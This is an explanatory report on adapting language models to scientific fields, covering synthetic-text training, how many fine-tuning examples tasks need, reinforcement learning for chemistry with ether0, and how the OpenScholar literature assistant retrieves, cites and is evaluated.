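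### Combining questions with documents

In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (March 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on up to 700 million tokens of either rewritten QuALITY stories or generated questions about them with explained answers. All of the models levelled off below retrieval, and the best was still 4.6% behind it in relative terms.

When an 8-billion-parameter model generated the text, training on questions was more effective per token than training on documents. Using a 70-billion-parameter generator improved the documents by 4.5% on average but made almost no difference to the questions. Han and colleagues suspected that questions mainly train a model to recall and use its knowledge, while documents mainly supply facts.

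They tested this by replacing half of the rewritten stories with questions about medical records. These questions contain nothing about the stories, yet the model learned more about the stories per token of story text from the mixture than from rewritten stories alone. Questions about the stories worked even better, so those questions must also supply some facts. Allen-Zhu and Li had seen a related effect with their invented people. When they mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even with one biography per person.

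Training on an equal mix of questions and Active Reading documents raised accuracy log-linearly up to 700 million tokens. Accuracy reached 67.0%, a 2.6% relative gain over the untrained model with retrieval, which scored 65.3%.

The team then added what they call focal rewriting, in which each request to rewrite a document also includes a question for the new text to focus on. Otherwise, the generator tends to return to the same few topics, however much its style varies. Accuracy rose to 68.2% with focal rewriting, a relative gain of 4.4% over retrieval.

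The table shows results for the final recipe on three tests. "Retrieval" means the model before this training, with passages in its prompt.

| Test | Model | Retrieval | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (QuALITY) | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| Stories (QuALITY) | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| Medical records (LongHealth) | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
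| Medical records (LongHealth) | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Financial reports (FinanceBench) | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Financial reports (FinanceBench) | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training beat retrieval in five of the six cases, but most of those leads are small. Chance alone could shift a score by about 4 points on LongHealth, which has 400 questions, and by about 8 on FinanceBench, which has only 150. Training's clearest lead was with Llama on the stories. Combining training with retrieval beat retrieval alone in all six cases, by an average of 5.9 points, or 9.1% in relative terms. A group that can train a model therefore has good reason to keep its retrieval system as well.

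Part of the gain may come from better answering, because the generated questions trained the models to explain their answers and the models in the retrieval column had no such practice. Retrieval is also an easier baseline to beat than reading the full story. The retrieval system supplied eight excerpts for each question, and some questions depend on the whole plot. With the complete story in its prompt, GPT-4 scored 86% in the 2024 study.

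### Seven prompts may be enough

A much simpler method does about as well as EntiGraph. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, wrote seven fixed prompts and applied each of them to every document again and again. The prompts ask for:

- the key concepts
- a mind map
- the implications of the text
- questions that need critical thinking
- a case study
- a discussion between two readers
- an explanation in the style of a teacher

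Llama 3 8B scored 57.0% after training on 455 million synthetic tokens that SPA generated from the QuALITY stories. EntiGraph scored 56.2%, which is too close to show which method is better, but SPA used a weaker generator that costs about a fiftieth as much. Active Reading scored 51.8% with the same cheap generator. Some of the study strategies the generator proposed were poor, and training on the text from those strategies left the model scoring lower than it did before training.

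The gain was much larger on 200 Wikipedia passages. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 31.3% to 91.3% closed-book, and scored 91.4% with the passages provided. This took 120 million tokens, about 4,000 times the original text. The passages are short and each answer is a phrase from the text, so this kind of learning is easier than following a story.

Tang and colleagues also tested less varied synthetic text. SEAL, a rival method, uses reinforcement learning to train the generator to write whatever raises test scores most. It was ahead when there was little synthetic text, but its output became repetitive and it ended at 74.2% on the same passages. With the same amount of text, each of SPA's seven prompts scored 2 to 9 points lower alone than all seven did together. A smaller set of prompts did slightly better than the full set on the Wikipedia passages but slightly worse on the stories. A laboratory with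 no test questions of its own should probably start with the full set.

The ranking of these methods is less certain than the need for variety. Lin and colleagues found Active Reading better than generated questions, while Han and colleagues found the reverse when an 8-billion-parameter model generated the text. Han and colleagues think this is because their answers included explanations, and in their tests, training on bare answers worked poorly. They also found that every generated text should name its source, such as a story's title and author, because the model otherwise had trouble connecting a fact to the right document.

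### How much synthetic text would 500 papers need?

Larger models need less synthetic text. Han and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on the stories and estimated how much synthetic text each would need to match the score it gets with retrieval. The last column applies their ratios to 500 papers of 10,000 tokens each, or 5 million tokens.

| Model size | Synthetic tokens per original token | Synthetic tokens for 500 papers |
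|---|---|---|
| 14B | 102 | 510 million |
| 8B | 142 | 710 million |
| 4B | 177 | 885 million |
| 1.7B | 813 | 4.1 billion |

For the 14B model, the estimate is 5 million × 102 = 510 million, extrapolated from a test on stories. The requirement could be higher for papers, which contain more unfamiliar terms and numbers than stories, or lower, because 500 papers from one field repeat much of the same background.

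The ratios are uncertain even for stories, because the team fitted its curves to runs of up to 88 million tokens. The stories contain about 1.75 million tokens by the team's count, so a ratio of 102 means nearly 180 million, about twice the largest run. The estimate for the smallest model is 16 times the largest run. A better retrieval system would also raise the score that training has to match.

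The computing cost is modest. For a generator with M parameters, a model in training with N parameters and D synthetic tokens, Han and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations as

C ≈ 2MD + 6ND

The first term covers writing the text and the second covers training on it. If a 70B model writes 510 million tokens and a 14B model trains on them, the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations. That would take 16 hours at the peak speed the team assumes for an NVIDIA H100 processor. Real jobs run well below peak speed, but even a job ten times as long would take only 160 GPU-hours. AstroSage 8B's continued pretraining took about 15,000, on different hardware. More than 60% of the operations go into writing the text, so shrinking the generator would reduce the total more than shrinking the trained model by the same proportion.

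A laboratory can also test the approach on a small scale before paying for the full run. If accuracy rises log-linearly with the number of tokens, the laboratory can use runs with 50 and 100 million tokens to estimate roughly how much each further doubling will add.

### What 193 technical manuals taught a model

The tests above mostly ask for facts or for an understanding of one document. In *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues at Hitachi (2026) looked at harder questions in a very small field, the company's JP1 software for managing computer systems. Their 193 documents, mostly manuals, came to 18.3 million tokens, or about 95,000 per document. This corpus was about ten times the size of the QuALITY stories.

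The team continued pretraining Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on these documents and a larger amount of general Japanese text, then fine-tuned it on 12,305 question-answer pairs that GPT-4 had written from the manuals. The main test used ten customer questions that had been too hard for the service desk. The model answered each question ten times, and a language model checked the answers against an expert's requirements.

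To see where the model failed, the team first gave it only the question, then added the relevant passages from the manuals, and finally added the conclusions that follow from those passages. After three passes of continued pretraining, the trained model did as well with the question alone as the starting model did with the right passages in its prompt, so by this measure it no longer had a problem recalling the facts.

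However, only 39% of the trained model's answers were correct. Giving it the conclusions raised its score considerably, so it had been failing to work them out from facts it could recall. It still made mistakes in writing the full answer, whereas GPT-4o, without this training, got more than 90% right when given the conclusions.

Experts also rated answers to 20 questions. They found 10 of the trained model's answers useful, compared with 7 from the starting model with retrieval and 8 from GPT-4o. With only 20 questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. The experts found none of the answers good enough to send to a customer unchanged.

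Training on the original manuals worked better in this study than training on the original stories did in the EntiGraph study. The model was nine times larger, manuals often repeat the same terms and procedures, and the question-answer pairs restated many facts in new words. Any of these could explain the difference, but the study doesn't separate their effects. The general Japanese text was useful, because without it the model memorised the manuals slightly better but became worse at composing answers.

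A research assistant would probably hit the same limit, since scientists often ask what follows from several results together. Qwen2.5-72B dates from 2024, and Tsunokake and colleagues suggest trying the same training on reasoning models, if it can be done without the models losing their ability to reason.

### Errors from the generating model

A model trained on synthetic text also learns the generator's mistakes. In the 2024 EntiGraph paper, Yang and colleagues checked part of the text by hand and reported no factual errors. For a more careful count in the thesis, the researchers drew 150 sentences at random from the 455 million tokens of synthetic text. They judged about half to be interpretation and did not check those. The source supported 94.4% of the remaining 70 or so (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 98.6%).

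That rate is good for a single sentence, but synthetic corpora are very large. If sentences average 25 tokens, a corpus of 510 million tokens contains about 20 million of them. With the same proportions, roughly half a million sentences would make a factual claim that the source doesn't support.

Scattered errors may do little harm, because the correct version of a fact should appear much more often than any one wrong version. A mistake the generator makes every time is more dangerous. If it consistently misreads a unit, or drops the condition that a result holds only at low temperature, the training text will repeat that error in hundreds of different wordings, and that variety makes the error easy to learn.

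Grounding each synthetic text in its source reduces the risk of errors, and so does filtering. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) uses a prompt that asks a language model to find the exact words in the source that a generated question depends on. If the passage contains nothing relevant, the model marks the question as hallucinated. This catches invented topics more easily than subtle errors, because a question can be based on a real sentence and still have a wrong answer. A laboratory would need its own scientists to check a sample of the synthetic text, especially numbers and conditions.

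Yang and colleagues warn that models generating synthetic text may make more errors on complex research papers than on stories. The closest thing to a test on scientific text is in Yang's thesis, which applied EntiGraph to 15 lecture transcripts from courses on subjects such as data science and machine learning, totaling only 124,000 tokens. After training on 32 million synthetic tokens, Llama 3 8B's score on exam questions rose from 48.3% to 53.9%.

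That is encouraging, but a lecturer explains a settled subject in plain words, while papers put much of their content into equations, tables and figures and sometimes contradict one another. The financial reports, the closest match for the tables in papers, produced the lowest scores in Han and colleagues' study and were the only case in which retrieval beat training. Tang and colleagues list heavy numerical reasoning and rapidly changing knowledge among the cases they did not test.

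## How many examples does a specialised task need?

A laboratory often needs a model to do one job rather than learn a whole literature. The job might be predicting whether a new alloy will form a single phase, or giving every answer in the same format. The training data is a set of labelled examples, each pairing an input with the right answer. Depending on the task, useful results have taken anywhere from about fifty examples to tens of thousands. The number depends largely on whether the starting model already has the knowledge the task requires.

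### Predicting properties from fifty examples

In 2024, Kevin Jablonka and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on chemistry questions written in ordinary text. One task concerned high-entropy alloys, which mix several metals. GPT-3 predicted from an alloy's formula whether the metals would form a single uniform phase. According to Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, GPT-3 trained on 50 examples did as well as conventional models trained on more than 1,000. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a review article, says the team also tested GPT-3 on alloys for which Google found no exact match, to check whether it was repeating answers from the web.

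Some of the same researchers then tried the method on 22 datasets that chemists and materials scientists already had. In *Assessment of fine-tuned large language models for real-world chemistry and material science*, Van Herck, Gil and colleagues (2024) used three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They turned each dataset into questions to be answered 0 or 1, usually meaning below or above the median, so that guessing would score 50%.

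With 80 training examples, a fine-tuned model sorted molecules into high and low viscosity with 80% accuracy, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning. With 500 examples, a fine-tuned model identified reactions with a low energy barrier 94% of the time, compared with 89% for a random forest and 91% for XGBoost, two standard methods that combine many decision trees. Fine-tuning's lead over these methods was usually only a few points, and it had no lead on several datasets, though Van Herck and colleagues call it superior in most cases. Its more dependable advantage is convenience, because a chemist can put a formula or the name of a raw material straight into the question, while the conventional methods need someone to convert it into numbers first.

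The failures suggest a rough minimum. Sixteen measurements of one reaction's yield produced no useful model. Two hundred examples were too few to teach a model to recognise a nanoparticle's structure from its X-ray scattering pattern, while 1,800 gave 97% accuracy across seven structure types. Twenty examples seemed to be enough to predict whether a synthesis would succeed, with 89% accuracy, but that left only five of the dataset's 25 entries for testing. The smallest datasets also needed many more training passes. After ten passes through those 20 examples, the models had not even learned to answer with a 0 or a 1.

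When examples are plentiful, conventional models can be far more precise than language models. *Regression with Large Language Models for Materials and Molecular Property Prediction* (2024) reports that Llama 3's average error in predicting a molecular energy fell from 3.18 electronvolts with 1,000 training molecules to 0.75 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 110,000. The best specialised predictor had an error of 0.006, about 17 times lower. If each further tenfold increase in data reduced Llama's error by the same factor as the last, it would need roughly 3 million molecules to match that.

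### Putting the examples in the prompt

The newest general-purpose models can use a small set of examples without fine-tuning. In *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks* (October 2026), Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues gave 60 molecules with their known properties to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to predict the same property for 40 others. They wrote the molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents atoms and bonds as a line of text. They compared GPT-6 Astra with eleven chemistry models pretrained on molecular structures, each adapted with the same 60 examples.

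The team measured most of the results with

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the true value, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. Perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. Astra beat the best chemistry model on five of six properties. The table shows three of them, with a further comparison: standard numerical descriptors of each molecule, fed into a model pretrained on tables of data.

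| Property | Best chemistry model | Standard descriptors | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in water | −4.66 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Energy released on dissolving in water | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Energy of the lowest empty orbital | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The descriptors are the stronger baseline here, so comparing Astra with the chemistry models exaggerates its advantage. For each property, the team chose the chemistry model that scored best on a set of only 10 molecules, which may help explain the very poor result for solubility. Astra lost on the sixth task, predicting which molecules block an enzyme called BACE1. Ostarkov and colleagues suggest that the chemistry models did well on this task because their training data are mostly molecules relevant to biochemistry.

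Astra may also have been trained on some of the answers, because the molecules come from widely used public datasets. To check for memorisation, the team shuffled the property values in the prompt so that the examples were useless. All three general-purpose models in the study still predicted better than expected, and the team suspects that Claude Opus 5.5 had memorised some answers. A model can also do this without memorisation, by ignoring the nonsensical examples and reasoning from the structure. Astra's lead could be smaller on unpublished compounds.

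More data narrowed the gap between the chemistry models and Astra. On the orbital energies, the best chemistry model scored 0.72 with 100 examples, 0.91 with 1,000 and 0.97 with 10,000, while Astra scored 0.93 with 1,000. Astra with sixty examples in its prompt therefore matched a chemistry model trained on somewhere between 100 and 1,000. With very large datasets, Astra's reasoning may no longer fit within its output limit, and a trained predictor is the practical choice.

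### Some tasks need dozens, others thousands

Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured how the number of examples needed varies between tasks by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks from fields including science, medicine and law, using 50 to 5,000 examples. Accuracy jumped with the first 50 examples on some tasks, but on others it hardly moved until the training set reached a certain size, and then rose sharply. Performance tended to level off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. The model's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how many examples a task needed, since tasks with similar starting scores could differ greatly.

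A laboratory can roughly estimate how many examples a task needs by labelling 32, chosen from those on which the model is least confident. Je and Raffel measure how well the examples' gradients (the directions in which training on each would move the model's weights) agree. A small set should be enough if the gradients agree, but the task probably needs more examples if they conflict.

From this agreement they predict A, the average share of the possible improvement that the model achieves across training sets of different sizes. The curve for the task is then approximately

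f(x) = x^p, where p = (1 − A)/A

Here f is the share of the possible improvement, and x is the size of the training set on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the scale runs from one example at x = 0 to 5,000 at x = 1. For a task with A = 0.8, p is 0.25, and the model makes 90% of its gain at x = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, or about 270 examples. With A = 0.5, it needs about 2,100 examples to make the same share of its gain. The predictions of A had an average error of 8.6%, which is small enough to tell these two cases apart but too large to determine the exact number of examples needed.

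### Tone is easy to teach, facts are hard

Fine-tuning has a reputation for teaching style well and facts badly. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab tested both on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in *From Style to Facts* (2025). For style, they rewrote chatbot conversations in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic, and trained a model on roughly 500 to 700 conversations in each tone. Another language model then matched the trained models' answers to the tones and got 96.3% right, where guessing would give about 10%. For facts, they trained Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about sports and weather events that happened after its original training. It answered only 11% of questions about those events correctly.

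A tone is much less information than hundreds of dates and statistics, and the two tests also differed in format. To separate the causes, Zhao and colleagues trained nearly 700 more models on matched sets of facts. Whether the facts concerned the real world or a character that the model was to play made little difference. Three other things did:

- Training on questions and answers worked much better than training on articles, even when the test was to fill in a blank in an article.
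- Numbers were harder to learn than names and categories. The models usually gave a number of the right size but the wrong value, such as 912 donors instead of 578.
- Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, although the training text grew in proportion.

Like the model trained on Hitachi's manuals, these models had trouble reasoning with new facts that they could state if asked directly. Exercises help with recall. In *SELF-TUNING*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that practice on other documents raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on new biographies from 6% to 37%, still below the 55% it reached when given the document.

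#### New facts can damage old ones

Trying to teach facts through fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate about what it already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first asked Google's PaLM 2 each question many times, with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. They recorded its most probable answer and several random samples, and sorted the questions into groups by how often the model was right. They then fine-tuned the model on questions from one group at a time and tested it on new questions from all the groups. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

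| How the model answered the training questions beforehand | All test questions, training stopped early | All test questions, after 50 passes | Well-known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

After long training on unknown facts, the model got almost half of the well-known ones wrong. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the damage, but the model then learned few of the new facts. The best training questions were those the model had sometimes answered correctly before training. They seem to have taught it to recall facts it knew only weakly.

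Gekhman and colleagues also trained on mixtures and summarised the results as

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

where K and U are the shares of the training set that consist of known and unknown facts the model has learned so far. With a half-and-half mixture, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. Once it has learned the other half too, the prediction drops to 36.4%.

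Newer open models behave the same way. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy did not fall this way when the team left out the unknown facts.

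The model seems to forget because new names resemble ones it already knows, not because it runs out of capacity. Teaching a model that an invented city called "Bergadena" is in Greece made it worse at locating real cities such as Milan. When the team replaced the invented names with random strings, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Chemical and gene names often resemble one another, so a scientific model could be especially vulnerable, although the experiments did not test such names.

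Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 points by self-distillation. FrontierMat's developers used a form of this to move evidence into the weights. Here, a frozen copy of the model, made after one pass over the known facts, serves as an anchor, and training minimises

L = L_task + λL_distill

where L_distill grows as the model's probabilities drift away from the copy's. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. If a laboratory only wants to teach a format, it can instead train just the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and freeze the rest. In the experiment, that model learned the format and only 1% of the unknown facts, and kept its accuracy on the old ones.

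### Learning from answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs someone to supply good ones. The model tries a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, such as designing a molecule with a given formula.

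Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, used this method to build ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in words and answers with a molecule or a reaction. They started from Mistral Small, a general-purpose model, without continued pretraining on chemistry. The training set had 640,730 problems, including predicting the product of a reaction, working out how to make a molecule and modifying a molecule to make it more soluble.

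For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer receives a reward r, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is about +1.7 and the other three get about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answer and lowers it for those in the other three. If all four are right or all four are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns almost nothing from the problem. Such problems could make up 90% of a batch, so the team kept a store of problems that the model had recently solved only some of the time, and returned to them more often.

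Reinforcement learning also can't start if the model never succeeds, so the team began with supervised fine-tuning on 14,021 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose reasoning model. Many of these were wrong, since R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many categories, but they showed the form an answer should take. The team then trained seven models, each on a group of related tasks, collected 186,010 of their correct answers to fine-tune a single model, and finished with reinforcement learning on all the tasks.

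ether0 reached 70% accuracy at predicting reaction products after 46,000 training reactions. The Molecular Transformer, a conventional model trained on nearly 480,000 reactions, scored 64.1% on the same test. When Narayanan and colleagues retrained the Molecular Transformer on ether0's own set of about 60,000 reactions, its accuracy stayed below 30%, while ether0 passed 30% after a tenth of the data.

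ether0 needed far fewer examples than the Molecular Transformer, but not less computing. The Molecular Transformer was trained from scratch, while ether0 started from a large pretrained model and made many attempts at each problem. The last stage of ether0's training alone used 384 GPUs for four days, or about 37,000 GPU-hours, more than twice what AstroSage 8B's continued pretraining took.

The quality of the checking also limits training. A program can verify a molecular formula exactly, but ether0's rewards for solubility came from another model's predictions, and those for synthesis planning relied on the Molecular Transformer. On these tasks, a high score partly means agreement with a model that may be wrong. The team also had to penalise implausible chemical groups that appeared in the answers during training.

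Ether0 beat the general-purpose models of early 2025 on every type of problem with an open answer. On multiple-choice questions, for which it had far fewer training examples, it scored 50.1%, slightly below the 52.2% of OpenAI's o1. The training removed Mistral's ability to hold a conversation and follow general instructions, so a laboratory could use Ether0 for a set of chemistry problems but would need another model for the rest of an assistant's work.

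### Can 1% of the examples replace the whole set?

A laboratory that already has thousands of examples may not need them all. *Towards Efficient Medical Reasoning with Minimal Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2026, reports that 1% of a medical fine-tuning set can match the whole. Its method, DIQ, favours examples that are difficult and that also have a strong influence on training. Paper Notes, a site that summarises research papers, lists the scores for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averaged over nine tests:

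| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 19,000 | 43.4 |
| 10%, selected | 44.0 |
| 1%, selected | 42.8 |
| 1%, random | 39.4 |

Training on about 190 selected examples gave scores within a point of training on all 19,000. But 190 random examples scored only 4 points below the full set, so the other 99% of the data added little. The selection method also used 180 further examples from the nine tests' own tasks to judge which training examples were useful. Someone had to produce all 19,000 examples before the method could choose among them, so it reduces training time but not labelling.

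Other results from 2026 are mixed. *InstructDiff* (2026) reports 56.4% on medical questions with a selected 10% of the data and 53.1% with all of it. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), training on a selected 30% gave better scores than the full set on one medical test with both models, but worse scores on another. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) selected 1,000 medical reasoning examples from a larger set, and its method scored at most 1.7 points higher than the next-best one.

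Methods for selecting training examples often do only slightly better than random choice. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (October 2026), training on the best selected 5% of examples scored 2.1 points higher than training on a random 5% with Llama 2 7B, but only 1.0 point higher with the newer Qwen3 4B. Training Qwen3 on the full set scored 1.1 points lower than training it on the random 5%. A capable starting model may learn little from a large set of uneven quality, and may even get worse. For a new task, a few hundred carefully checked examples are a sensible start, and a test at that size will show whether more are worth collecting.

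### Examples and gains by task

The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for the orbital energies, which use R².

| Task | Examples | Score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether an alloy forms a single phase (GPT-3) | 50 | Level with conventional models | Conventional models needed over 1,000 |
| Sorting molecules by viscosity | 80 | 80 | 50 by guessing |
| Sorting reactions by energy barrier | 500 | 94 | 91 for XGBoost |
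| Predicting orbital energies (GPT-6 Astra, examples in the prompt) | 60 | 0.85 | 0.53 for the best chemistry model |
| Writing in a set tone | 500–700 conversations | 96 | 10 by guessing |
| Recalling recent events | 259 articles | 11 | No untrained score reported |
| Predicting reaction products (ether0) | 46,000 | 70 | 64 for a conventional model with 480,000 |
| Answering medical questions | 190, selected | 42.8 | 43.4 with all 19,000 |

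## How does a literature-retrieval assistant work, and how good are its answers?

A literature-retrieval assistant searches a library of papers for passages related to a question, and a language model then writes an answer that cites them. OpenScholar is a useful example because its developers, most of whom work at the University of Washington or the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released the code, the models and the library. Asai, He and colleagues first described the system in a 2024 preprint, *OpenScholar*, and *Nature* published the study in February 2026. The system can use either GPT-4o or a smaller 8B model, which the team trained for the job, to write its answers.

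### From a question to ten passages

OpenScholar's library holds 45 million open-access papers. The team split the main text of each paper into 250-word passages, about 234 million in total. They attached the paper's title to each passage, which helps when the passage doesn't mention the paper's subject.

A small language model called an encoder then turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the same encoder turns it into a vector too, and software looks for the passages whose vectors are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

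sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The dot product q · p multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results, and |q| and |p| are the lengths of the two vectors. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

OpenScholar takes the 100 closest passages and adds results from two other searches. In one, the language model writes keywords, and Semantic Scholar, Ai2's search engine for papers, returns the ten most cited papers for each keyword. The other is a web search restricted to academic sites.

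A second model, the reranker, then scores every candidate by reading it together with the question. This lets it look for the particular detail needed to answer the question, which the encoder could not do because it processed the passages before anyone asked the question. The reranker would be far too slow to run on 234 million passages, but it can handle the several hundred that the searches return.

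Suppose someone asks which process produces hot electrons in laser fusion. In this invented example, each text has a vector of two numbers, though real vectors contain hundreds. The first number shows how much the text concerns laser fusion, and the second how much it concerns hot electrons. The question's vector is (0.80, 0.60). All the vectors have a length of about 1, so the similarity between two vectors is their dot product.

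| Passage | Vector | Similarity | Reranker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Hot electrons can heat the fusion fuel too early and weaken its compression. | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| B. In a laser-driven plasma, two-plasmon decay accelerates electrons to high energies. | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| C. Hot electrons in solar cells lose their energy as heat. | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Passage A's similarity is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.96. A ranks first in the vector search because it covers both subjects, although it doesn't state what produces the electrons. The reranker puts B first because B answers the question.

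OpenScholar also takes account of how often other papers have cited each source, and allows at most three passages from any one paper. For questions that need several papers, it gives the best ten passages to the writing model. Favouring highly cited papers probably helps filter out weak work, but it also puts new papers at a disadvantage. Experts who reviewed the answers complained that some suggested papers were outdated or less relevant than better-known ones.

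### Drafting, criticism and citation checks

The writing model drafts an answer with numbered citations, each to one of the passages. It then writes up to three comments on its own draft. One comment in the preprint, for example, is that a draft covers results on only one type of task and should include results on others. If a comment identifies missing material, the model also writes a new search query, and the software adds the passages found by that search. The model revises the draft once for each comment.

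In the last step, the model looks for claims that need a citation but lack one, and adds citations from the retrieved passages. A weakness of this check is that the same model writes the answer and decides whether the passages support it.

### ScholarQABench

To test the system, Asai and colleagues built ScholarQABench, which includes 2,967 new questions written by researchers in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. Most of the questions have no reference answer, and for the 2,759 in biomedicine and neuroscience, the team could measure only the quality of the citations. Experts wrote answers to another 108 questions, spending almost an hour on each.

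The main results on correctness come from the remaining 100 questions, all in computer science. For each question, experts listed the points that a good answer should include, 4.4 on average. A language model checks the answer against this list, counting essential points twice as much as optional ones. The result makes up 60% of the score. The other 40% covers general qualities, including length, expertise, citations and excerpts from papers.

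The citation score combines precision P, the share of citations that support their sentence, with recall R, the share of sentences needing support that have it:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table shows both scores on the computer-science questions, out of 100.

| System | Correctness | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, closed-book | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with passages from the library | 52.4 | 31.1 |
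| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, closed-book | 41.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with passages from the library | 46.7 | 26.1 |
| OpenScholar 8B | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| PaperQA2, an earlier assistant | 45.6 | 48.0 |

OpenScholar 8B scored 6.1 points higher than closed-book GPT-4o and 5.5 points higher than PaperQA2. Part of its lead over GPT-4o comes from the marking scheme, which gives credit for citations and excerpts that a model without documents can hardly provide. Asai and colleagues note that systems lacking these tend to score poorly even when they do fairly well otherwise. With passages from the same library, GPT-4o scored about as well as OpenScholar 8B on correctness, but its citations were worse.

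#### Invented and unsupported citations

Without retrieval, GPT-4o invented 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% of those in biomedicine. OpenScholar 8B invented none, and it can hardly do so, because its citation numbers refer to passages the software has already retrieved. The preprint's abstract gives a range of 78–90% for GPT-4o, which is too low for biomedicine by the team's own count.

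A real paper may still fail to support the sentence that cites it, but a citation score of 48 is a poor guide to how often this happens. The measure is strict because it scores each sentence separately and gives no credit when the citation is in the next sentence. On the 108 questions with expert answers, the experts' own citations scored about 43, the same as OpenScholar 8B's.

### Did the experts just prefer longer answers?

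The study's best-known result comes from sixteen researchers, mostly PhD students and postdocs, who compared the assistants' answers with the experts' answers to the 108 questions. Nobody judged answers to their own questions.

| Assistant | Preferred the assistant | Tie | Preferred the expert | Average length of the assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, closed-book | 32% | 14% | 54% | 281 words |
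| OpenScholar 8B | 51% | 12% | 37% | 579 words |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% | 7% | 23% | 716 words |

The experts' answers averaged 290 words. Both versions of OpenScholar wrote at least twice as much, and the assistant with the longest answers won most often. In the *Nature* version of the study, the experts averaged 424 words and the assistants 706 and 1,447, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026).

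Asai and colleagues tested whether length explained the preference. For 50 of the questions, they had GPT-4o shorten the answers written by OpenScholar's GPT-4o version to an average of 333 words. The judges still preferred the shortened answer or called it a tie 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full-length answers to all the questions. With 50 questions, the 75% has a margin of error of about 12 points, but it should have fallen much further if length were the main reason for the preference.

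However, the team ran this test only on the GPT-4o version, and a shortened answer can keep the best points of a long one, while the human writers had no long draft to condense. The evidence for the 8B version is weaker. Judges found its answers useful more often than the experts' answers and rated them higher for coverage, which is easier to achieve in a longer answer, but they rated them lower for organisation and relevance.

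The judges' preferences are good evidence that researchers found the answers useful. Wide coverage was the most common reason in the explanations that Asai and colleagues analysed. But the comparison doesn't show that the assistants were more accurate. Judges spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little time to check many citations, and the team acknowledges that the judges may have focused on overall writing quality instead of checking facts.

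### How much training data each part needed

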